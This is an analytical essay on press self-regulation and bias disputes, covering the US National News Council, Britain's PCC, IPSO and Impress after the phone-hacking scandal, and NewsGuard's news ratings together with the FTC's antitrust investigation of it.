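Accuracy in Media, a conservative group that looks for liberal bias in the press, was one of the first to complain. It objected to the CBS commentator Eric Sevareid's use of the word "heavily" about coverage of a massacre in Vietnam. The council decided that a commentator was entitled to use it.

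The group did better against The New York Times. In February 1974 the paper ran a front-page story about a National Academy of Sciences study of the effects of herbicides in South Vietnam. The Academy had not yet released its report, and the story relied mainly on a dissent by a minority of the authors. The council ruled that the Times should have drawn readers' attention to the information in the full report. The Times refused to answer the council's questions or comment on the ruling, but it printed a news item about the ruling.

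The council also rejected another conservative complaint, from the Catholic Defense League, which opposed abortion. The League objected to four articles in the Times, including a book review that it considered insulting to Catholics. The council reviewed each article and found the complaint unwarranted. All nine members who voted agreed, including Rusher. A conservative's vote to clear the Times might have persuaded other conservatives. However, six of the nine worked in journalism, so a suspicious reader could equally have concluded that the press was protecting itself.

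The council's ruling on ABC's 1974 documentary "Oil: The Policy Crisis" shows how it judged fairness. Mobil Oil complained that the documentary was biased and listed 32 statements that it considered inaccurate or unfair. *Moments of Truth* (1975), a survey of broadcast journalism, reprints the council's report in full. The council found no seriously misleading errors of fact. It acknowledged that ABC had chosen facts suggesting that the oil industry had manipulated government policy for its own profit, but it said ABC had every right to do this and dismissed the complaint. However, it criticised the network for leading viewers to expect a balanced programme. ABC had told Mobil that it had researched the subject "from every conceivable point of view".

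Under this standard, a broadcaster could be as one-sided as it liked if it got its facts right and did not pretend to be balanced. The council therefore did not have to decide what a fair account of oil policy would look like, a decision that people with different ideas of fairness would have disputed. But Mobil had asked whether the programme was fair, and the council's answer was about how ABC had described it. Ritter and Leibowitz admitted that the ruling might satisfy neither side.

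The council took a similar approach to an NBC documentary, "I Want It All Now!", which portrayed the people of Marin County, California, as self-indulgent and narcissistic. The case attracted considerable attention. The council heard six hours of testimony at a public hearing, and MPR's *Spectrum* (1978) broadcast excerpts. The council concluded that NBC had misled viewers by presenting the people in the film as typical of the county, and that two brief disclaimers did not correct this impression.

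### The limits of voluntary evidence

Because the council could not demand evidence, it sometimes had to take a news organisation's word. The Columbia Journalism Review (1977) printed the council's ruling on a complaint by Richard Cook, a former Nixon aide. John Dean, once Nixon's lawyer, had said on NBC that Cook helped to block an early investigation of Watergate. Cook alleged that NBC had in effect paid for the interview. NBC had paid $7,500 for an option on Dean's book, but said that it had dropped the option before the interview. The council asked for the contract but never obtained it, and cleared NBC based on statements by the network's officials and Dean's agent. One member, the former congresswoman Edith Green, dissented, arguing that NBC or Dean could have settled the matter by producing the contract.

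Accusers could be just as unhelpful. In October 1973 Nixon told a press conference that the networks' reporting was "outrageous, vicious, distorted". All three networks agreed to give the council transcripts of any broadcasts he identified. Over the next three months the council sent the White House two telegrams, made at least fifteen calls and held three meetings, but Nixon's press secretary said he had neither the time nor the staff to draw up a list of broadcasts. The council announced that it could not proceed. A politician who makes a general accusation of bias has little reason to replace it with a specific one that a neutral body might reject.

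### Why the council failed

Before the council opened, The New York Times announced that it would not cooperate. Its publisher, Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, told his staff in a memo that the paper would give the council no information or explanations and would cover its activities only when they were newsworthy. (Salant quotes the memo from Patrick Brogan's 1985 history of the council, *Spiked*.) Sulzberger objected that hearings would call the paper's credibility into question through an unfair procedure, with one organisation acting as investigator, prosecutor and judge.

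Ritter and Leibowitz replied that a complaint was more like a civil case than a criminal one, because it had no prosecutor, only two parties in dispute, and both had the right to be heard. This answers only part of the objection, because the council's own staff gathered evidence for the members who would rule on it, and Ritter and Leibowitz conceded that a losing party could appeal only to the same members.

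The Times also said that submitting to the council would encourage "an atmosphere of regulation". Salant had once shared this fear. In 1969, when a colleague at CBS suggested a press council, he replied that its judgments might become the government's. The FCC had already, in effect, adopted the broadcasters' voluntary code and used its licensing powers to help enforce it. White House memos in *Moments of Truth* show that in 1969 Jeb Magruder, a Nixon aide, suggested using an FCC monitoring system, antitrust investigations and the tax authorities against unfriendly media. A plan he drew up the following year included a "watchdog" committee to tell the public about biased reporting. The memos are unrelated to the council, but they suggest that editors were right to worry about who might use its findings.

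Salant changed his mind after the FCC's chairman informally assured the task force that the agency would ignore any findings against broadcasters. Other defenders argued that an independent council would make regulation less likely, because people could take their complaints about the press to the council instead of a government hearing. Ritter and Leibowitz pointed out that British publishers had expressed the same fear about their own press council in the 1950s, but no repressive regulation had followed.

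American newspapers also had strong constitutional protection. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had attacked. Chief Justice Burger mentioned the council as an example of a voluntary alternative. The decision made it harder to argue that a council would lead to government control of newspapers, but it probably also weakened the case for joining one, because papers that the government could not force to print replies had less need of a voluntary system to prevent regulation.

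Time magazine judged that the opposition of the New York Times "effectively doomed the council from the start", though in 1974 Ritter and Leibowitz had reported that all three networks and the Washington Post were cooperating. The Associated Press was opposed, and ABC's New York station later refused to supply a tape or transcript for a case about a misleading trailer for its news. By 1984 Time described ABC as uncooperative and NBC as unenthusiastic. CBS gave the strongest support, promising to report on air any findings against its own news division. Resistance did not follow political lines, since Rupert Murdoch disliked the council as much as the Times did.

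The lack of coverage did even more damage, because publicity was the council's only sanction and the organisations it judged controlled most of it. An outside committee that evaluated the council for its funders praised its work but urged it to make itself better known. The Columbia Journalism Review began printing the council's rulings in 1977, which helped them reach journalists but not the general public. By contrast, only five British newspapers refused to print a ruling in the first fourteen years of Britain's press council.

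Sulzberger argued that the council should earn coverage like any other organisation and that many of its rulings were too minor to be news. Salant replied that the council welcomed criticism but could not survive being ignored. After he became its president in 1983, he asked editors and network executives to report its decisions. They listened politely and turned him down. The council had rejected most complaints and repeatedly defended the right to publish one-sided journalism, but this leniency had not won their support either.

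Because foundations funded the council, nobody could accuse the networks of paying for favourable verdicts. But it also meant that the council started without a base of support in the industry, and the president of the American Society of Newspaper Editors dismissed its members as busybodies. Salant still thought the idea was sound. In a speech five weeks after the council closed, he predicted that news councils would return once the press saw the need for them, and not because "outside do-gooders" had imposed them.

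### The Minnesota News Council

Minnesota's newspaper association had already founded a state council in 1971, the Minnesota Press Council, which later became the Minnesota News Council. Half of its 18 members were journalists, and a justice of the state supreme court was its chairman. The council began by declaring its independence from the association, to avoid looking like a tool of the industry.

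In the council's first case, a state legislator complained about reports that he had voted for a liquor tax after lobbyists entertained him at a restaurant. He dropped his libel suit so that the council could hear the complaint. The council found that the meeting had never happened, and every newspaper in the state publicised the ruling, including the one that had printed the story.

A later case was closer to a dispute about political bias. After two legislators voted against a resolution urging Congress to stop funding the Vietnam War, the *Worthington Daily Globe* ran the headline "Rep. Erickson, Rep. Long Vote Continued Support for War". The council required the two sides to meet before a hearing. The paper offered the legislators space for a long reply, but they wanted a front-page retraction. The council ruled that the headline was inaccurate and unfair, and that the paper should correct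 its own mistake rather than leave that to the legislators. It refused to judge the opinions in a related editorial.

Local participation made the council harder to ignore. Newspapers had helped create it and published its decisions, and editors had to meet the people who complained about them. Even the *St. Paul Dispatch-Pioneer Press*, a major paper that did not support the council, attended its hearings and sent it complaints that the paper could not resolve. Ritter and Leibowitz concluded that the press and the public had accepted the council. But they were advocates, the council had decided only eleven cases, and their evidence about the St. Paul paper came from an interview with its editor.

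The council's long life is better evidence. It was still working in the 1990s. According to the magazine AJR, Mike Wallace of *60 Minutes* presented a report on it that decade and told viewers that he publicly supported state news councils. It had closed by June 2012, when Washington State's council was the last in the country. That month, iMediaEthics reported on the Washington council's ruling about stories by KIRO, a Seattle television station. KIRO did not attend the hearing, and its news director said only that the station stood by its stories.

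## British press regulation after the phone-hacking scandal

The National News Council failed largely because some of the most powerful American news organisations would not take part. British newspapers, by contrast, joined and paid for their own complaints body, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). The PCC lost its credibility after failing to uncover illegal phone hacking at the country's best-selling Sunday paper. Britain now has two rival press regulators, one that has most of the newspapers as members and another that is officially recognised as independent.

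### The Press Complaints Commission and phone hacking

The newspaper industry set up the PCC in 1991 to replace an older press council. HoldtheFrontPage's *Press Complaints* explains that its job was to make newspapers and magazines follow the Editors' Code, which covers issues such as inaccuracy, privacy and harassment. Most of its members came from outside the press, but a board of newspaper executives raised the PCC's money from publishers, chose its chairman and appointed the committee of editors that wrote the code.

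In January 2007 a court jailed the royal editor of the *News of the World* and a private investigator for hacking the voicemail of royal aides. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) investigated but did not question Andy Coulson, the paper's editor at the time of the hacking, because he had resigned. In July 2009 *The Guardian* reported that hacking at the paper had been much more widespread. The PCC inquired again, and that November it announced that it had seen no evidence that the *News of the World* had materially misled it. It also criticised *The Guardian*'s stories.

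In July 2011 *The Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The *News of the World* closed within a week, the PCC withdrew its 2009 report, and the government set up a public inquiry led by a senior judge, Lord Justice Leveson. The PCC had no power to compel evidence and, like the National News Council, had relied on what a news organisation chose to tell it.

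Leveson reported in November 2012. He concluded that the PCC was a complaints handler that had presented itself as a regulator, and that it lacked independence because the industry controlled its money, rules and most important appointments. Membership was also voluntary, so the PCC could do nothing when the publisher of the *Daily Express* and *Daily Star* dropped out in 2011.

### Recognition by an outside panel

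Leveson recommended that the press continue to regulate itself, but through a body whose independence outsiders would check. Many newspapers objected to any law on press regulation, so the main political parties set up the scheme through a Royal Charter, a formal grant from the monarch like those that govern the BBC and many universities.

The Charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which assesses regulators and does not hear complaints about newspapers. The Panel's *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and independent of government, Parliament and the press industry. A regulator that wants recognition must meet 29 published criteria. According to the Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025), these cover independence, impartiality, secure finances, standards, transparency and complaint handling.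 The Panel examines the regulator's own evidence and a sample of its cases, and asks the public for information. It repeats this review two years after recognition and every three years after that, according to its *2025 Cyclical Review of IMPRESS* (2025).

The criteria cover how a regulator works, so the Panel never has to decide whether a particular article was fair. People who disagree about fairness might still agree that editors should not choose who judges their work.

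Parliament added a strong incentive to join a recognised regulator. Under Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, a publisher that hadn't joined one would usually have had to pay the legal costs of anyone who sued it, even if the publisher won, while a member would usually have been safe from paying the other side's costs, even if it lost. Recognised regulators had to offer cheap arbitration, and the idea was that a publisher that refused this option should pay for the more expensive court case. But the section never took effect because no minister brought it into force.

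### IPSO and Impress

Most large publishers rejected the Charter system and replaced the PCC with the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which opened in September 2014. IPSO has never applied for recognition, and the Panel says it does not meet the criteria. A smaller body, Impress, won recognition in 2016.

| | IPSO | Impress |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 1,500 print and 1,000 online titles, including most national newspapers | About 200 titles in the early 2020s, mostly small local, specialist or investigative ones |
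| Main funding | Member publishers, through the Regulatory Funding Company | At first, donations from a Mosley family charity; also members' fees |
| Rules | The Editors' Code, from a committee made up mostly of editors | Its own code |
| Recognised by the Panel | No | Yes |

The IPSO membership figures come from *Complaining to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO)*, a guide for the public from the ICO, the data protection regulator. Several prominent papers belong to neither body. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* lists The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Evening Standard and The Independent among the publishers that handle complaints themselves.

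Impress depended on money from Max Mosley, a former head of world motor racing. Mosley had won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008 over a story about his sex life, and afterwards campaigned for tighter controls on the press. His family's charity promised £3.8 million to a separate trust, which passed the money to Impress. The trust was meant to keep the donor at a distance, and the Panel accepted the arrangement. The newspapers' trade association challenged the Panel's recognition of Impress in court and lost in 2017. The court found that the Panel had acted lawfully, but the ruling gave an editor at the *Daily Mail* or *The Sun* little reason to trust a regulator funded by a man who had fought the tabloids.

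The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP Annual Recognition Report February 2025* (2025) acknowledges that no national title has joined Impress. So although Impress has repeatedly passed outside checks on its independence, it has gained no authority over the papers whose conduct led to the Leveson Inquiry. Its members are also much smaller than IPSO's, so comparing the two bodies' complaint numbers would reveal little about which is stricter.

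### How many complaints succeed

IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025 and investigated 555 of them. Press Gazette gives the outcomes of those investigations:

- Publishers and complainants settled 193.
- IPSO set aside 191 because another complaint was leading on the same article.
- It rejected 62 after a ruling.
- Complainants gave up on 56.
- IPSO upheld 53, in full or in part.

Both sides quote accurate but very different percentages from these figures. Nathan Sparkes and Tom Chivers write for Hacked Off, which campaigns on behalf of victims of press abuse. Their report, *Untrusted and unaccountable* (2026), leads with the statistic that IPSO upheld just 1% of complaints (53 of 6,534, or 0.8%). IPSO prefers to say that 68% of its investigations ended in a favourable outcome for the complainant. That figure seems to come from adding the 53 upheld complaints to the 193 settlements and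 dividing by 364, the number of investigations left after removing the 191 duplicates. Complainants won 46% of the cases that IPSO ruled on, a higher rate than the third or so that the National News Council upheld.

The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) rejects the 68% figure as a measure of public protection. The Panel calculates that fewer than 4% of all complaints succeeded, even if every settlement counts as a success. It found that the share of complaints upheld was below 1% in 2023 and 2024 as well.

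These percentages can't show whether IPSO decided correctly, because many complaints to any press regulator are hopeless. According to its *Annual Report 2024*, IPSO rejected 6,217 complaints without investigation, including 185 about publications it did not regulate, 140 that arrived too late and 26 about taste. It rejected the largest group, 3,840, because it saw no possible breach of the code. To judge whether IPSO is too lenient, somebody would need to reread a sample of those. Sparkes and Chivers complain that IPSO does not publish its reasons for dismissing them. In 2024 IPSO also changed its rules so that it no longer has to write an individual explanation to everyone it turns down. It said staff could spend the time on stronger complaints, but the Panel fears that people will find it harder to understand or challenge a rejection.

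The number of complaints is not much help either, because one article can dominate a year's total. In 2022 IPSO received more than 25,000 complaints about one Jeremy Clarkson column in the *Sun* on the Duchess of Sussex. In May 2026 it received nearly 25,000 about coverage of Misan Harriman, chairman of the Southbank Centre, a London arts venue. Ponsford (2026) reports in *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* that these came through a website that writes detailed complaint letters at the click of a button. IPSO suspected that AI had generated many of them, and some people named as complainants said they had not agreed to share their data with IPSO. A regulator that treated complaint numbers as a sign of bias would now be very easy to manipulate.

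### The case against a regulator that the press pays for

Critics of IPSO argue that it repeats the PCC's basic fault. The Regulatory Funding Company pays for IPSO with money it collects from member publications (Russell, 2024, *Media regulator announces new five-year funding settlement*). The company also has a say in IPSO's rules, and Lord Black, an executive of the group that owns *The Telegraph*, has a role in it (Sparkes, 2026, *IPSO ties itself in knots over Telegraph complaint*). By IPSO's own account, the regulated publishers voted to approve the 2024 change to the rules on how much explanation it owes to people who complain about them, which supports the critics' argument.

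The critics' best evidence is the Panel's finding that, by May 2026, IPSO had never used its powers to fine publishers or to open a standards investigation into serious, systemic failings. IPSO also can't make a publisher apologise. Press Gazette's *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* reports that a man using a false name deceived a *Telegraph* journalist, and the paper published a story about a banker's family that did not exist. IPSO upheld an accuracy complaint, but the paper would not explain how it had come to publish the story. The Panel calls IPSO a de facto trade body. Ramsay and Barnett's *IPSO* (2021) is harsher, claiming in its subtitle that publishers set the regulator up "to avoid scrutiny".

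IPSO replies that it regularly rules against its members, including the largest. In 2025 it upheld 12 complaints against *The Telegraph*, more than against any other title. Some concerned a front-page claim, based on faulty sums, that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant. Its decisions don't all help one political side either. That year it upheld complaints by Richard Tice, deputy leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, against the *Sunday People* and the *Daily Record*, and a complaint by the Muslim Association of Britain against *The Telegraph*.

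IPSO also cites two external reviews of its work. The second, published in 2023 by the former senior civil servant Sir Bill Jeffrey, found IPSO "well-led and managed" and a good influence on the industry. Its defenders can also explain the lack of formal investigations by pointing out that IPSO sometimes deals with publishers informally. After concerns arose in 2024 about a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza, the *Jewish Chronicle* removed them and apologised, and IPSO then worked with the paper on its standards.

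Industry funding doesn't make each IPSO ruling suspect. IPSO's funding is settled for five years, so publishers can't cut it right after losing a case, and members sign contracts that oblige them to comply. But the contracts expire, and IPSO would be in serious difficulty if several large groups declined to renew. Publishers might influence IPSO without contacting it about a case, because its staff know how far they can go before members leave. This influence would be hard to detect in individual rulings, but it would help explain why IPSO has never issued a fine.

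### The charge of state control

Publishers argue that a free press cannot answer to a system the state created. Lord Faulks, then IPSO's chairman, welcomed the end of Section 40 because publishers "cannot be forced into state-backed regulation of the press". Dinnage (2026) expresses the same fear more strongly in *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*. Dinnage accuses the actor Hugh Grant, Hacked Off's best-known supporter, of a long-running campaign to censor newspapers, and warns the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, against listening to him.

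Sparkes answers that the state doesn't control anything. His test is whether any arm of the state can affect what the regulator does, and he says none can under the Charter. More than 900 organisations have royal charters, and most are independent of government. The newspapers themselves proposed a charter, which he says would have let them keep control of their complaints body.

In 2026 the lawyer Jonathan Coad asked IPSO to rule on this dispute. He complained that *The Telegraph* had inaccurately reported that Hacked Off wanted "state regulation" and that Grant might be close to winning "state control of Britain's free press". IPSO refused to investigate because people differ over what counts as state regulation and the paper could describe the Charter system in this way. IPSO had a point, since "state control" is as open to dispute as "fairness". But it was also deciding whether one of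 its own members had fairly described the main alternative to IPSO, and Hacked Off would be very unlikely to accept its answer.

"State control" seems to me an exaggeration for a system in which no minister hears complaints or appoints the regulator's members. But Sparkes's test is too narrow, because it covers only present powers. Parliament set a heavy financial penalty for staying outside the system, and a later Parliament could change the terms. American broadcasters had a similar worry about the National News Council.

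Parliament repealed Section 40 in the Media Act 2024, which removed the publishers' most concrete objection, but no national newspaper has since joined Impress, and IPSO has not applied for recognition. Some publishers may object to the Charter on principle, even without the penalty. Others may prefer a regulator they pay for, and the repeal removed the main cost of choosing one.

### Critics on both sides

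IPSO has faced political attacks even though most newspapers are members. Conservatives have mostly accused it of restricting opinion. *Eroding the Free Press* (Heaven, 2019), a report for the centre-right think tank Policy Exchange, criticised IPSO's guidance to journalists. When IPSO ruled in 2023 that Clarkson's column was discriminatory, Press Gazette reported that Fraser Nelson, editor of the conservative magazine *The Spectator*, had suggested his magazine might leave. In 2024 IPSO ruled against *The Spectator* for describing the writer Juno Dawson, a transgender woman, as "a man who claims to be a woman". The ruling was widely criticised, but the magazine complied with it.

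The following year IPSO upheld the Muslim Association of Britain's complaint about *The Telegraph*'s coverage of allegations the politician Michael Gove had made in the House of Commons. Attenborough's *Parliament urged to investigate press regulator in free speech row* (2025) reports that three former cabinet ministers objected that IPSO had reprimanded a newspaper for quoting Parliament. EA WorldView's *Why Muslims (Don’t) Matter* explains that IPSO objected only to the paper's omission of the association's rebuttal. *The Telegraph* published a correction at the bottom of the article.

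These cases are the best evidence that IPSO has some legitimacy with the papers it judges. *The Spectator* and *The Telegraph* each disliked a ruling and carried it out anyway. Their contracts required them to, but they have also chosen to remain members.

Critics on the left say IPSO is too lenient with newspapers, and their complaints grew much louder in August 2026. Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor, died by suicide after weeks of press coverage of allegations against him. Good Law Project, a campaign group that called the coverage racist, counted 249 articles in 15 national outlets over 22 days (*Jason Arday*, 2026). *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate* (Barber, 2026) reported on a letter demanding that IPSO say whether the coverage was proportionate. *Polanski brands press regulator ‘toothless’* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026) reported that the Green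 Party's leader had attacked the whole system.

A complaints body is badly equipped to grant the letter's request. IPSO usually considers one article at a time, and a series can be excessive even if every article in it is accurate. Political bias presents the same difficulty, because a newspaper can slant its coverage through its choice of stories without printing a false sentence.

Polls suggest that the public leans towards the critics, although campaigners helped publicise them. In a Deltapoll survey for Good Law Project, taken soon after Arday's death, 54% of British adults said the press needed "much tougher independent regulation". The group reported that 24% disagreed in its article but 28% in its chart; the chart's figures add up to 104%, so the lower number is probably right. In an earlier poll, reported in The Canary's *Inaccurate, misleading and intrusive press reporting is causing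 serious harm* (2026), 54% favoured a regulator independent of both press and government, 22% a statutory one and only 3% one run by the industry. IPSO would dispute that it is run by the industry. Both polls also asked about regulation in general, and people who want an independent regulator may still reject its decisions when it rules against a newspaper they like.

The government has not promised a new press law. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said only that it was "not neutral" about protecting the public (Taylor, 2026, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*). It has, however, proposed a different kind of incentive. *News publishers could be made prominent at top of Youtube* (Tobitt, 2026) reported in June on plans to make "trustworthy" news publishers easier to find on social media and video platforms. In October the Press Recognition Panel began asking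 what should qualify a publisher for this prominence. If only members of a recognised regulator qualified, most national newspapers would be excluded unless IPSO applied for recognition, and they would probably call the plan Section 40 in another form. If IPSO membership were enough, these newspapers would have no new reason to change.

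## NewsGuard and the dispute over its news ratings

NewsGuard is an American company that scores news websites out of 100 for reliability, whether or not they want a score. British newspapers, by contrast, can choose a press regulator such as IPSO or do without one. The journalist Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, founded NewsGuard in 2018. It takes no money from the sites it rates and explains its ratings in detail, so it avoids two of the main criticisms of IPSO. Many conservatives still consider NewsGuard biased, and since 2025 it has been in dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law.

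### How NewsGuard rates a site

NewsGuard chooses sites mainly by traffic, and aims to cover the sources that account for about 95% of online engagement with news in nine countries. It employs about 50 journalists as analysts. An analyst examines each site and drafts a report, called a Nutrition Label, with evidence for each part of the score. If the site seems likely to lose points, the analyst asks it for comment before publication and includes any reply in the label. Senior editors then check the draft. Each label lists its writer and editors, and NewsGuard publishes complaints from the sites it rates.

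The score comes from nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists the points for each and the reasons a site might pass or fail. A site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

A hypothetical small conservative site covers trade and industry. Many of its articles state as fact that foreign exporters pay the whole cost of American tariffs. The site labels its advertisements, writes sober headlines and names its editor. But it doesn't disclose its owner or writers, it mixes opinion with news, and it hasn't published a correction in over a year.

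| Criterion | Points | Imaginary site |
|---|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Depends on the analyst |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Depends on the analyst |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Fail |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Fail |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Pass |
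| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | Fail |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | Pass |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 | Pass |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 | Fail |

The three passes give the site 22.5 points, and the rest of its score depends on the tariff articles. NewsGuard counts a claim as false if clear, credible evidence contradicts it and a reasonable, careful person would be unlikely to make it. The New York Fed's finding that Americans bore nearly 90% of the cost of the tariffs would probably be enough to meet this test. But the analyst must also decide whether the site publishes such claims at a level that shows "a clear disregard for factual accuracy".

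If the analyst decides that it does, the site loses 22 points, and probably the next 18 as well, because NewsGuard lists failing the first criterion as a reason to fail the second. Losing both leaves the site at 22.5, in the lowest band, "Proceed with Maximum Caution". If the analyst sees the claim as an exaggeration in otherwise decent reporting, the site could pass both criteria and score 62.5, which NewsGuard calls "Credible with Exceptions".

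One judgment can move a score by 40 points. NewsGuard accepts that pass-or-fail marking makes some scores less precise, but says partial marks aren't feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites. It used to give sites with 60 points or more a green mark and all others a red one, which made small differences look larger. Readers now see the score itself, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*.

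The site could also gain 25 points without rewriting its tariff coverage, by naming its owner and writers and separating comment from news. It could remain openly one-sided, because NewsGuard allows a site to have a point of view if it tells readers so. The National News Council took a similar position when it accepted that ABC could make a one-sided documentary but criticised the network for promising a balanced one. Many publishers respond to the ratings. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began its lawsuit against the FTC, NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts.

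### The charge of bias

The best-known evidence against NewsGuard comes from the Media Research Center (MRC), the conservative group that runs NewsBusters. The MRC took a list of outlets from AllSides, which rates news with politically mixed panels, and averaged their NewsGuard scores. Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias* reports that outlets on the left averaged 91 points and outlets on the right averaged 66. The averages had changed little in a year.

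The MRC also cited the examples of Politico, *The Washington Post* and *USA Today*, which had perfect scores. In the MRC's view, all three had tried to bury the story of Hunter Biden's laptop before the 2020 election by treating it as disinformation. *USA Today* had also employed a reporter who fabricated sources.

These examples bear more directly on bias than the averages do, because the MRC uses them to allege that NewsGuard excused serious failures by mainstream outlets. But NewsGuard's rules allow a site to pass the first criterion despite major mistakes if it generally corrects them quickly, or if it has stopped publishing false content in recent months. To show a double standard, the MRC would need to match each example with a conservative outlet that lost points over a similar lapse.

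The averages are also a poor guide to a typical outlet. Outlets tend to pass or fail the two most heavily weighted criteria together, so a 25-point gap would appear if five in every eight conservative outlets failed both and the two groups were otherwise identical. A reader would need the Nutrition Labels to see which criteria the outlets failed and whether the evidence was good.

NewsGuard responds that it scores Fox News higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. NewsGuard picked these pairs, so they show only that a conservative outlet can score higher than a liberal one. The company also points to critics on the left. Within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, sued it for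 defamation in 2023 and lost. But Vallone and colleagues' experiment on the hostile media effect suggests that both sides would complain whether or not the ratings were fair.

### What unequal results can prove

A difference in average scores could arise because NewsGuard chose unrepresentative sites, because its analysts were harder on conservatives, or because conservative sites broke the rules more often. Jula Lühring and colleagues examined NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries. *NewsGuard* (2025), the Complexity Science Hub's summary of their study, makes a good case against the first explanation. The researchers checked the American, British and German lists by hand and found that NewsGuard had missed almost no news sites with substantial traffic. The few missing sites did not lean systematically to one side.

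Right-leaning sources scored lower in America, and also in Germany and Austria, where left-leaning sources scored nearly twice as high on average. Lühring attributes the American gap to the many small partisan sites on the right that lack editorial practices and transparency. Some of this is easy to verify, since anyone can check whether a site names its owner. But the explanation fits the whole database better than it fits the MRC's list, which included large outlets such as Fox News and the *New York Post*.

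The institute wrote in its headline that the study "finds no bias", while Lühring said more cautiously that an inherent bias "seems unlikely". Her caution is right, because low scores can't show whether the analysts applied NewsGuard's criteria equally strictly to both sides.

One way to check NewsGuard's ratings is to compare them with other raters'. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. NewsGuard therefore broadly agrees with other experts about which sites are reliable. But the experts could all share a bias. If every expert marked conservative sites 15 points too low, their ratings would still agree, just as two AI graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Many of these experts are journalists or fact-checkers, so their agreement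 will not reassure conservatives who distrust those professions.

Mosleh and colleagues (2024) addressed this objection in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election campaign. Twitter later suspended conservatives much more often than liberals, which looked like bias, but the conservatives had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did.

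If 20% of one group and 5% of another break a rule, enforcing it evenly will punish members of the first group four times as often. Mosleh and colleagues concluded that platforms with politically neutral policies against misinformation should expect unequal results.

Republicans also rated these sites poorly, so liberal experts cannot be the only reason for the sites' bad reputation. But ordinary people may mark a site down because they have never heard of it, and the study was about Twitter users rather than NewsGuard's scores. It shows that a gap can arise without bias, but bias can also cause part of a gap. If conservative outlets deserved 10 points fewer on average and the analysts unfairly took off another 15, the MRC would have found the same 25-point difference.

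A rule with the same wording for everyone can also favour one side, depending on what counts as breaking it. NewsGuard takes 12.5 points from a site that pushes a point of view through "clearly one-sided story selection" without saying so. Many conservatives believe that *The Washington Post* does this. An analyst who regards the paper's choices as ordinary news judgment will pass it, while a plainly conservative site that does not describe itself as conservative may fail. Both sides could agree on which stories the *Post* had printed and still disagree about whether it broke the rule.

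Equal averages would not prove fairness either, because a rater could produce them by judging the side with worse outlets more leniently. A more informative test, similar to Anthropic's paired prompts, would have conservative and liberal raters apply the nine criteria to similar lapses by left-wing and right-wing outlets, with the outlets' names removed. Researchers could then compare their judgments with NewsGuard's.

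### How advertisers raised the stakes

The National News Council could only publish its opinions, which the organisations it judged often ignored, but a low NewsGuard score can cost a site money. Software usually places companies' online advertisements automatically, and NewsGuard cites an industry estimate that an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites. It says that in 2019 the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, which the Kremlin controls. Advertisers and their agencies buy "brand safety" services, including ratings, to avoid such embarrassments. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists advertising companies, technology platforms and AI providers among its customers.

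Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster and website with a low NewsGuard score, has campaigned against NewsGuard since 2022. NewsGuard suggests that Newsmax resents scoring below Fox News and other conservative outlets that it competes with for advertising. That may be true, but a publisher that sincerely thought its rating was unfair would have the same financial reason to fight it. Newsmax could send comments to NewsGuard or publish a complaint on its site, but it could not appeal to anyone outside NewsGuard. It lobbied Republican politicians instead, and several House committees opened investigations in 2023.

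Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts", possibly in breach of competition law, to censor conservative and independent media. He also said that a State Department centre had funded it. NewsGuard says that a small part of its past revenue came from government agencies that licensed its data on foreign disinformation, and that it has signed no US government contracts since 2021. President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025.

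### The FTC's antitrust case

Under American competition law, an advertiser can generally avoid a website for any reason, but an agreement among competing advertisers or agencies to avoid it can amount to an illegal group boycott. A shared list of unreliable sites could make such an agreement easier to organise, since each company would know which sites the others were avoiding.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It contained 31 requests for documents and information going back to 2018, covering the company's methods, finances, customers and correspondence. Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* explains that the FTC was investigating whether advertisers and agencies had used "brand safety" lists to coordinate where they placed ads. The FTC sent similar demands to other rating organisations,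 advertising agencies, trade associations and advocacy groups, 17 in all.

Under this theory, the ratings need not be biased, because competitors could organise a boycott around a perfectly accurate list. NewsGuard's records could also contain evidence of an illegal agreement even if NewsGuard had not joined it.

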